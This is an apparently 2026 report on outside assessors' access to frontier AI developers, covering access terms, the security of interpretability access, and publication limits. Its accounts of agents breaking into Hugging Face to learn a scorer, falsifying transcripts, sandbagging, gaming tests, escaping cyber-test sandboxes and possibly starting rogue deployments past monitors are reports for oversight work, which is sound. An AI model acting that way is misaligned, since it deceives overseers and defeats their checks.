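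The break-in is less informative about training. METR's investigators thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Training that rewards high scores could well produce such a habit, but to find out whether it did, someone would have to compare earlier checkpoints and look at what had earned rewards.

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test some early checkpoints before release. Outsiders can use those checkpoints to compare versions of a model, but they can't see what the developer rewarded or penalised in between. Apollo therefore wants training records as well as checkpoints.

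### METR's risk report on four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed companies instead of a single model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast their models were improving. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, about as long as the Code suggests for one model.

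METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission. It split the question into means, motive and opportunity. Outsiders can learn a good deal about means by testing the models, and something about motive by reading the models' reasoning. To assess opportunity, they need to know how the company secures its systems and monitors its agents, which they can't learn by querying a model.

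METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against attempts to detect and stop them. It expected this to change substantially within months as models improved. METR has also stress-tested Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, as it did OpenAI's, and found new vulnerabilities there too.

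METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the exercise as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. That may be right, but the companies still controlled a lot. Any company that disliked where the work was heading could have left without explanation at any point before approving the use of its private information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so its report doesn't show which one is doing worse.

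Reviewers given private material can still reach an unfavorable conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. Although Anthropic had given the reviewers additional unpublished material, METR's original review found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. An outsider with only the published report might have reached the same view, but Anthropic could then have replied that the missing support was in documents the reviewer hadn't seen.

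### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July, about two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, METR set out the questions that outside investigators of such incidents should answer and the access they might need. OpenAI then gave the three outside investigators access for two days and invited them back twice, for six days in all. METR's *Featured Research* dates their report to 26 August and lists it as a partnership with OpenAI.

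About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation joined the attack. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in six eight-hour days, each of the three investigators would have had to get through about eight items a minute, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read for them. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said afterwards that there was a lack of good approaches for understanding what AI agents are doing and aiming at when many of them work together, according to Mother Jones.

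A longer stay would have helped, and the investigators shouldn't have needed an invitation to finish their work. But they already had more material than they could read, so more files would not have solved their main problem. They could have checked a random sample of the messages by hand to measure how often the AI readers made mistakes, but that sample could easily have missed the few messages that explained the whole attack.

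### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its second exercise, which covered only Anthropic and ran from August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR described its access to data on Anthropic's research as "unprecedented", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

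In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of how its models were progressing, and that METR could draw its own conclusions. He acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check.

METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The data included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October.

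These models changed the answer. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at the released models could reasonably see one sudden jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks that reading doesn't hold up once the internal models are included. An outsider with only public data could therefore have used sound methods and still reached the wrong conclusion, which is a stronger argument for access than any the companies have made.

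METR also needed both the scores and the interviews, because employees' accounts of their own work would alone have given it a poor idea of Anthropic's pace. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The scores suggest that the company's overall progress had roughly doubled. The two numbers measure different things, and people can finish their own tasks much faster while the company waits for computers or decisions.

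### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September, during METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Anthropic pledged to have independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. McCandlish later said METR's exercise was separate from this pledge and had begun well before it. Anthropic has since arranged for staff from Faculty to work inside the company.

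Developers can easily promise "employee-like access" because access varies so much among employees. A company may give only a few employees access to the weights of its best model, and an engineer on one team may know little about what another team is training. But most employees can look things up, message colleagues and follow leads without asking permission for each step. An outsider who can't do these things has to know in advance what to ask for.

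In October METR published more precise proposals for what outsiders need. It wants to examine developers' internal incidents, whether their agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is accelerating their research. When reviewing incidents, METR also wants to check whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour, as in the example of the deleted tests. For experiments on unreleased models, it wants access that includes the training code and the company's simulation tools.

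### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. Transluce has published its terms in some detail. Apollo Research's terms come from its own announcement, as Mowshowitz and UA.News relay it, and those for METR and Goodfire come mostly from OpenAI. A dash in the table means the term is unconfirmed.

| Provider | Question | Duration | Models and records | Who approves its staff | Employees it may speak to | What OpenAI can refuse |
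|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would anyone notice? | Four months | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, code, training data, reasoning and rewards from training runs, flagged behaviour | – | Those OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Information it considers infeasible to provide, a security risk or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable |
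| Goodfire | What is going wrong in training, and how can OpenAI's researchers fix it? | – | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | – | – | – |
| METR | How do models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | – | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts in training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run | – | – | Work outside the selected run and the agreed access |
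| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documentation | OpenAI | Researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones | Any request for more access |

Apollo's and Transluce's assessments should last well over the Code's 20 business days, even with holidays. Otherwise, the pilot doesn't fit neatly into the levels proposed in January. Apollo, METR and Transluce can question models and checkpoints, which is level 1, but they can also see training records or transcripts of the kind in level 3. Only Goodfire's announced work clearly requires access to activations. The announced terms don't mention fine-tuning, although METR may be able to include it in its experiments to draw out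 a model's behaviour.

This trade could be sensible, since searching the right training documents was enough to win the reward-model game. But exposing Cedar in the sandbagging game took fine-tuning. If one of OpenAI's models is hiding an ability, assessors who can read its records and talk to it may miss that ability, even if a few hours of extra training would reveal it.

Apollo's access suits some of its questions better than others. Apollo will examine a claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, and it gets the training data, the model's reasoning and the rewards, which is roughly what an investigator would ask for. Apollo will also check a claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised it the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. If the monitors missed every attempt,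 the flagged cases would look the same as if there had been no attempts. Apollo would also need a sample of unflagged activity, or some other way to measure how much the monitors miss.

METR has better access here because it gets the records of the model's attempts at tasks whether or not a monitor flagged them. However, according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

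OpenAI can withhold things from both Apollo and Transluce, but on different terms. With Apollo, it needs one of the listed grounds and can't withhold information merely because it makes the company look bad. That promise is valuable, but the "intellectual property" ground could cover almost any record of how OpenAI trains its models, and an assessor who hasn't seen a document can't easily tell why OpenAI withheld it.

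Transluce's published terms have no comparable list of grounds, and OpenAI decides on each request for more access. But Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI will probably refuse fewer requests because it might have to explain its refusals to that committee.

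Transluce employees need OpenAI's approval to work on site, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models. The published terms don't cover what happens if OpenAI rejects someone for having criticized the company, which it could describe as a conflict of interest.

### Is this what OpenAI promised?

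Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI gives its outside assessors too little access. Boise State Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx, who says the access is very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asks readers to imagine an employee who may discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

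Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which mostly retells the radio report, names one of them as Tomek Korbak. It says he was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, and that he accused OpenAI of treating auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. Pravda.ru is a weak source, but the complaint closely matches the published terms, under which each assessor gets a question and the materials for it.

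OpenAI says it based the assessors' access on what each evaluation needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

OpenAI's other defence, that there is no standard for embedded evaluations, reasonably explains awkward or inconsistent terms in a first pilot, but it is a poor answer to the charge of a broken promise, because Altman himself had named employee access as the standard. Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is running the pilot with credible partners and without being legally required to, but he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also noticed that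 OpenAI cited the White House accord but did not mention the September pledge.

Whether the restrictions matter depends on what the assessors are looking for. An assessor who wants to know whether a test for deception works can learn a lot from the test, the transcripts and the model, without reading the company's messages. She may need those messages if she is looking for a problem that nobody has told her about, because an employee may have mentioned it to a colleague but the formal records may not include it. At Anthropic, METR's evidence on productivity came partly from informal polls of employees on Slack.

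The approved list could also discourage the people who know most from speaking up. An employee who is worried about her manager's decision may keep quiet if Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before talking to her. OpenAI could fix this without opening its message archive, for instance by letting any employee speak privately with the assessors about the questions they are studying.

Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. By then Transluce should know which requests OpenAI turned down in the pilot, and readers will be able to compare that list with the terms of the new agreement.

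## How can deep access be given without leaking the model?

OpenAI can refuse a request from Apollo Research on grounds that include security, and security can be a good reason. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model, and whoever has the copy can train away its safeguards, so a theft endangers the public as well as the company's profits.

An interpretability researcher needs to run computations on the model and keep the results, which are often far smaller than the model itself, but she doesn't need her own copy of the model. Most proposals for secure access try to let researchers take the results away without letting the model leak.

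### What do developers fear?

A leak of the model's weights would do the most damage. Developers also guard their methods, such as how they chose the training data, what they rewarded and which experiments failed. A rival who knew all this could build a similar model without stealing the original. The scores and launch dates of unreleased models matter to competitors and investors, now that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations. A provider may also be easier to break into than the developer it works for.

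Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described two precautions under discussion in October 2026. Lab employees would watch embedded evaluators, and evaluators embedded at one lab could not work at another at the same time. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A likely example is a record of what earned rewards in training, which could help a competitor train a better model but could also help Apollo Research determine whether training encouraged subversion.

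Asking what a restriction would keep from leaking helps separate sound security objections from convenient ones. A ban on copying weights is clearly justified, and so is a delay before anyone mentions an unreleased model, since that secret loses most of its value at launch. If assessors can read training records only on the company's own computer, a ban on reading them protects only what the assessors could remember. That is sometimes worth protecting, because a valuable training technique may be short enough to describe in one sentence. But the case for a ban is weak if hundreds of employees can read the same records and any of them could leave for a competitor. Limiting which employees an assessor may talk to does not protect the weights.

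### Which kinds of access are most dangerous?

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce on this question. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and individual consultations with a total of 39 experts, including people from frontier labs and evaluators. Google supported the project. The taskforce rated how much each kind of access would help with each kind of harm. "High" means that the harm would be much harder to cause without that access. Some of the ratings appear below, and a dash means the taskforce thought the harm didn't apply.

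| What the outsider can do | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read the answers | Medium | Low | – | Low |
| Read weights, activations and architecture | High | Medium | – | High |
| Change weights, activations or safety controls | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| See training data | – | High | Medium | High |
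| See test data and results | – | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to modify a model the riskiest kind of access, because tampering can affect everyone who later uses the model. A developer can remove much of that risk by letting the outsider fine-tune a separate copy in a sealed environment and deleting the copy afterwards. Access to fine-tuning matters because fine-tuning exposed one of the sandbagging models when other methods had failed.

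The second row groups weights with activations, which makes interpretability look riskier than it needs to be. The taskforce rated theft risk "high" there because someone could steal the weights or the architectural blueprint. Stealing the model is much harder for a researcher who can record activations but can't open the weights file.

The ratings are expert judgments, and the taskforce acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of its real examples didn't involve evaluators with deep access. In one, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have copied abilities from OpenAI's models through large-scale automated querying, a technique called distillation that requires only a customer's access. In another, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems.

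In February 2023, Meta sent copies of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Secure access is meant to let researchers study a model without receiving a copy.

### Why the analysis should run beside the model

Suppose a model has 80 layers and 8,192 values per layer, each taking up 2 bytes. For every token, a word or part of a word, it produces

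$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 1.3 MB of activations. A million tokens, roughly the length of seven or eight novels, give about 1.3 TB. A finished probe on one layer has 8,192 coefficients and takes up about 16 KB, which is 80 million times less.

Now suppose the developer allows only 100 MB a day to leave its systems. A model of this shape might have 70 billion parameters.

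| What someone wants to take out | Size | Time at 100 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on one layer | 16 KB | 14 seconds |
| A sparse autoencoder on one layer, with 65,536 directions | 2.1 GB | 3 weeks |
| The model's weights | 140 GB | Nearly 4 years |
| All activations for a million tokens | 1.3 TB | 36 years |

Throttling an auditor's connection hardly interferes with probing the model, but it makes smuggling out the weights impractical. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends throttling partly because it makes a large theft easier to notice.

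Other interpretability tools are much bigger. A sparse autoencoder would take three weeks to export or need a special exemption. The natural language tool that Anthropic's researchers used in the reward-model game consists of two trained copies of a model, so it could not be exported at all. An outsider would have to use it where it is and export the text it produced.

Raw activations can also give away the weights. Much of the work in a layer consists of multiplying a list of numbers $x$ by a fixed matrix of weights $W$ to get another list,

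$$y = Wx$$

If $W$ has 8,192 columns, a researcher who records $x$ and $y$ for 8,192 sufficiently different inputs can solve for the whole matrix, apart from rounding errors. About 6,000 words of text provide enough inputs. This method doesn't help her evade the daily limit, since the recordings contain more numbers than the matrix does. But activations can still reveal the weights, so it is safer for the developer to let only finished results out.

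A limit on file size still doesn't stop ideas from leaking, because a 16 KB file can hold about 2,700 words, enough to describe a training method. Someone therefore has to check what is in the files, and that person will usually work for the developer.

### Working on the developer's premises

Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site work, since it gives the developer full control over access to weights and training data. But in March 2025 they thought it was unfeasible because no international body could arrange inspections as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear sites, and governments would suspect foreign inspectors of spying. They recommended voluntary visits in the meantime.

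OpenAI was hosting outside researchers on site by the summer of 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, both were escorted and worked on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". They could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists a secure on-site environment among the protocols for the November pilot. Goodfire's assignment is part of that pilot, so a frontier developer has in practice chosen on-site work for outside interpretability research on its closed models.

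In principle, a researcher on site can do whatever the developer's own staff can do. She can open a checkpoint, record its activations and ask the engineers about anything odd. Most of what could leak is what she remembers. The company can reduce that risk with confidentiality agreements and with "cool off periods", which OpenAI's protocols include. In other fields, a cooling-off period is usually a wait before someone may take a job that would create a conflict.

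The main drawback of escorting assessors is the staff time it takes. If one OpenAI employee escorted every two of Apollo Research's six assessors for four months, the escorts alone would take a full person-year. Escorts also see which files an assessor opens and may guess what she suspects, and employees are unlikely to tell her anything awkward while an escort is listening. Recording what she does on the company's computers, which the RUSI taskforce also recommends, would protect the files about as well as escorts would. The security team could then review the logs without showing them to the people whose work she is examining.

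A ban on working for two labs at once could be an even greater burden, depending on whom it covers. If it applies to individuals, it will hardly affect a large consulting firm, but METR, which is much smaller, will have to plan around it. If it applies to whole organisations, METR could not repeat its joint exercise with four companies.

The provider also has secrets to protect. A developer that sees an evaluator's private test questions could train its next model on them. Goodfire will be using its main product, its platform, inside a company that recently proposed to buy Goodfire.

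### Sending the code to the model

A researcher can also work remotely by sending her analysis to the developer's servers. Suppose she wants a probe that detects false statements. She writes a program to collect the activations at layer 40 for 10,000 statements, fit the probe and measure its error rate. She debugs the program on an open model and submits it. The developer's server runs it on the closed model, deletes the activations and returns the probe and the error rate.

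Tlaie and Farrell call the fullest form of protected access "de facto white-box" access, because the researcher can run any process on the model without copying its parameters. They cite OpenMined, NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric as evidence that tools for studying large models privately or remotely already exist. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outsider who had tried white-box access to a closed model, remotely or otherwise.

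The developer has to build and maintain the interface, but can then add researchers at little extra cost. It must also control what the programs return, because a dishonest researcher could hide pieces of the weights in what looks like a list of error rates. Many answers that look harmless on their own can also add up to a leak. The taskforce therefore suggests restricting each interface to the task at hand and having someone review the pattern of queries.

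Those controls can ruin the research if they are slow. An interpretability researcher often can't choose her next measurement until she has seen the last one. If she needs 50 measurements in succession and waits a working day for approval of each, she will spend ten weeks on what could have been an afternoon's work. An automatic check on size and format would be much more useful to her than review by a committee.

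Tlaie and Farrell also suggest differential privacy, which means adding random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular record was in the data. The noise added to a simple count is typically about $1/\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a count would be off by about 10, which hardly matters if 2,000 conversations showed deception but makes the count useless if only three did. Since auditors often look for rare misconduct, noise suits published statistics better than the investigation. It also does little to hide a trade secret such as a training method.

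With remote access, the researcher also can't see which model she is studying. The developer could connect her to an older or better-behaved checkpoint, by accident or on purpose. To reassure her, the developer can provide a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. If the fingerprint is the same in every session, the model should be too. But the developer's own server reports the fingerprint, so she still has to trust the developer.

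### Confidential computing

A trusted execution environment can make that report more trustworthy. It is a protected area of a computer that keeps its code and data hidden even from the people who operate the machine. It can also produce a signed statement of which code it loaded. The developer and the provider each check this statement before handing over anything secret. The developer then puts in the weights, and the provider puts in its test questions and analysis program. The provider knows which file its program analysed, the developer knows that only the agreed program accessed the weights, and neither sees the other's material.

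In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered this the most promising way to keep both sides' inputs private, but they did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. The taskforce recommended it in 2026 to protect against theft and accidental exposure, but gave no example of an evaluator using it on a frontier model. Larger models are harder to protect this way. The 140 GB model in the example won't fit on a chip with 80 GB of memory, so the protection has to cover several chips and the connections between them.

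The hardware also can't detect whether a result reveals a secret, so the developer still needs to limit which results are released. A very capable attacker might learn something from the machine's timing or power use. And both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

This is awkward for exploratory research because the developer must approve each new version of the researcher's program. It is better suited to repeating a fixed test. Probes that work on one checkpoint can fail on the next, so a provider could use a sealed machine to rerun the same validation on each new checkpoint.

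### Can a developer prove something without showing the model?

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For example, a developer could publish a fingerprint $c$ and prove that it has weights $W$ for which

$$\text{fingerprint}(W) = c \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score}(W, T) \ge 0.9$$

where $T$ is an agreed test. A reader would learn that the model passed, without seeing the weights. In principle the second condition could concern activations instead, such as a probe's average reading on a set of conversations. If the developer also proved that the model serving its customers had the fingerprint $c$, it would settle whether it had tested the version it released, which an outsider otherwise can't check.

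Such a proof leaks very little, but it doesn't help a researcher discover anything, because both sides must agree on the question beforehand. If the probe is bad, the proof will certify a bad reading. Tlaie and Farrell cite concrete proposals for evaluating machine learning models this way, but say it is unclear whether these will scale to the most advanced language models.

Homomorphic encryption would let a provider compute on encrypted weights without being able to read them, but Tlaie and Farrell say it is far from ready for modern language models.

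A related technique, secure multi-party computation, lets several parties calculate a joint result from numbers they keep private. Suppose three developers have had 12, 7 and 5 serious incidents. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each then announces the sum of the pieces it holds. These sums add up to 24, and no company has revealed its own count. This is easy for a few totals but far more demanding for a computation as large as running a language model.

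Cryptography is thus most useful for confirming claims that people already know how to test. While interpretability researchers are still working out what to look for, a developer that wants them to find anything will have to let them work on site or give them a fast remote interface.

### When the provider is the weak point

A small nonprofit can't defend itself as well as a company with a large security department, and attackers know this. Tlaie and Farrell rank threats to remote evaluations by how capable the attacker must be and how much the threat depends on someone's intent. Espionage by a hostile government ranks highest on both scales. The lowest-ranked threat is an access key that somebody accidentally posts in public, letting anyone who finds it query the model.

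The taskforce cites a data theft that Google reported in August 2025. Thieves had stolen access tokens belonging to a chatbot made by Salesloft, then used them to take large amounts of data from companies that had connected the chatbot to their Salesforce accounts. Thieves could use an evaluator's login to get into a frontier developer's systems in the same way. The taskforce wants developers and evaluators to agree on a check of the evaluator's security before access starts, and it wants logins to expire automatically.

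It assigns every technical control to the developer and most of the procedures and contract terms to both sides, leaving none to the evaluator alone. A developer that refuses access because a provider's security is weak should therefore explain why the work can't be done on the developer's own computers, where the provider's network matters much less. Contracts can add penalties for leaks, though Tlaie and Farrell warn that they shouldn't weaken protections for whistleblowers.

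A test can also cause harm without anyone stealing a secret. In a cyber test, a model gets practice targets to attack, and the people running the test have to keep it away from real ones. In 2026, after misconfigurations, models from several developers reached real companies' systems during cyber tests run with the security firm Irregular.

OpenAI attributed the incidents at its testing partners to both the setup and more capable models, which suggests that neither side can prevent them alone. Whoever sets up the test must seal it off. The developer knows most about what its newest model can do, and it decides which safeguards the tester may switch off. A setup that contained an older model may not contain a newer one, so both sides should check it again whenever the model changes.

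The taskforce's ratings would not have drawn much attention to this danger. Its report mentions models that misbehave on their own but concentrates on what people do, deliberately or by mistake. The only risks the taskforce rated for access to tools and networks were bypassed safeguards and access that continues after it should have ended.

Much interpretability work can avoid the danger completely. For example, a researcher measuring activations on recorded conversations can run the model without tools or an internet connection. The Irregular incidents are a strong reason for developers to seal off cyber tests, but not to refuse this researcher access to activations.

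## What may a provider tell the public and the regulator?

An assessor who works on OpenAI's own devices still knows her conclusions when she leaves, but her employer's contract with OpenAI determines how much of them anyone else can read. Most of the restrictions protect real secrets, but they also change what a reader can infer from the finished report. Some of them can't be detected from the report at all.

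### Confidential unless approved

Nearly all this work starts with a non-disclosure agreement. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One agreement defines confidential information to include its own terms, the provider's work product, and whatever the provider learns about OpenAI's business and technology. The provider may use its work for non-commercial research but needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

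Without such an agreement, a provider would see little more than a customer does. But when a provider has signed one and publishes nothing about a model, the public can't tell why. The provider may have found no problem, found one that OpenAI wouldn't let it describe, or never tested the model. If the terms are confidential too, a reader can't even tell which of these explanations are possible.

Providers add rules of their own. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers. They may make specific points that public evidence supports, but not sweeping statements about a developer. These rules make developers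 more willing to share secrets with METR, but they also mean that a journalist who asks METR's staff how careful OpenAI is will get an answer based on public information.

### Review and redaction

A developer that reads a report before publication can correct mistakes and catch secrets included by accident. A right to approve the whole report also lets the developer block it. METR disclosed at the start of its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Lawyers can recognise a trade secret, but a communications department mostly looks after the company's reputation. A provider that knows the company could block its report may soften the wording before anyone asks, and readers can't detect that.

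METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. That judgment depended partly on five assumptions for which OpenAI had given assurances. METR published a summary of the assurances and warned that it had not verified any of them. One was that OpenAI didn't rely on the model for critical safety work, and readers can at least consider whether to believe it. Another concerned METR's forecast of how capable models might become over the next six months. For that one, the summary records only that OpenAI shared confidential information related to the assumptions, so outsiders can't judge it.

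A redaction right lets the developer remove particular passages and leaves the rest to the provider. OpenAI had this right over *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written after the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

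OpenAI had a reason for the limit, since a rival can use raw reasoning to learn how a model works or to train another model to imitate it. But a paraphrase contains the investigators' interpretation. If an agent's wording left it unclear whether the agent was planning an attack or only speculating about one, readers have to trust that the investigators understood it correctly.

OpenAI's comments went beyond confidential information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Those changes aren't marked with brackets. OpenAI could remove non-public facts but couldn't dictate conclusions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* included unflattering findings, such as that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy therefore overstated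 the problem in arguing that the report shouldn't be called independent because OpenAI had broad editorial control and could punish the investigators by restricting future access. But Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they were wary of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in again, and that this affected their drafting.

### Unreleased models and late reports

Under the 2025 excerpts, the outputs of OpenAI's non-public models are confidential, including those of any version or snapshot that isn't public when the provider wants to publish. The rule keeps competitors from learning about a model before its launch, but it can also leave readers with only the reassuring half of a result. For example, a provider might find that an early checkpoint lied about its test results and that the released version didn't. The launch makes the good result much easier to publish, but the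 provider still needs OpenAI's permission to mention the earlier lying, which may be the best reason to doubt that the fault is gone.

Transluce accepted a stricter rule for its six-week assessment. It will have access to at least one internal-only model but may publish results only on released ones. The agents in the Hugging Face attack came from runs that used both a named product, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an internal model. Under Transluce's terms, an assessor who found that the internal model was worse couldn't tell the public.

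In one of OpenAI's excerpts, most confidentiality duties end two years after the company shares the information, although trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. Two years is a long time in AI development, since OpenAI had a new flagship model less than a year after METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

A shorter delay can protect users, because anyone who reads how to hide an agent's actions from a monitor could try it before the developer has fixed the flaw. METR and Redwood Research finished their work on OpenAI's monitoring system on 11 August 2026 and published their summary 72 days later, on 22 October. The Hugging Face investigators published ten days after they last left OpenAI's premises. Patching may explain much of the difference. But agreeing a publication date in advance gives the developer a reason to patch quickly. If the delay is open-ended, the developer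 can postpone publication by patching slowly.

### What employees say

Apollo Research has a separate rule for conversations with OpenAI's staff. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. NPR reports that OpenAI pointed to this process when critics complained about restrictions on talking to employees.

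For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that her team switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing down training. She could be wrong, or thinking of a different monitor, and the rule stops Apollo from publishing her mistake as fact. If the monitor's logs have a week-long gap, Apollo doesn't need an attestation. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI. A formal answer at least commits the company to a position, but by asking, Apollo also reveals what somebody said. If only four people on Apollo's approved list worked on that monitor, their managers could probably guess who it was, so the rule may discourage employees from speaking informally with Apollo.

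### How the terms compare

METR negotiated more control for its Frontier Risk Report on four companies. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. No company had a right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor corrections and additions in response.

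A dash in the table stands for an unconfirmed entry.

| Work | Who controls the text | What the developer can keep out | What the provider can say about the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI has to approve it | Anything, by withholding approval | – |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR | Non-public information about the company itself | A general statement, and notes on gaps METR considers highly relevant |
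| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | The investigators, subject to redactions | Non-public information, apart from the broad scope and terms | A general statement, and descriptions in wording agreed with OpenAI |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | – | Sensitive information; the public gets only a broad summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Apollo reaches its own conclusions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions, and which attestations OpenAI declined |
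| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Transluce | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | What it requested, what OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Since 2025, providers have mostly moved from needing approval for a whole report to accepting the removal of particular facts. This is an improvement because a provider can publish a bad verdict even when it can't publish all its reasons. The change hasn't been steady. In the monitoring review, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions, although they had done so in some earlier work. Reuters reports that they expect more transparency next time.

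Apollo's protection for unfavourable findings is limited. OpenAI can't remove a finding for being embarrassing, but it can remove the confidential evidence behind it. Apollo could then publish the conclusion that training encouraged subversion without the training record that proves it. With little evidence to check, readers would learn much from that conclusion only if they already trusted Apollo.

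Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. Some variation makes sense, because an employee's remark needs to be handled differently from a test score. But readers who want to compare two reports will first have to compare the contracts behind them. Goodfire hasn't published comparable terms for its work at OpenAI.

### Can a reader allow for what is missing?

Providers have a partial remedy they call meta-transparency, the right to publish what they asked for, what the developer refused and what it removed. Transluce has promised to publish all three as far as its contract allows, and to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations.

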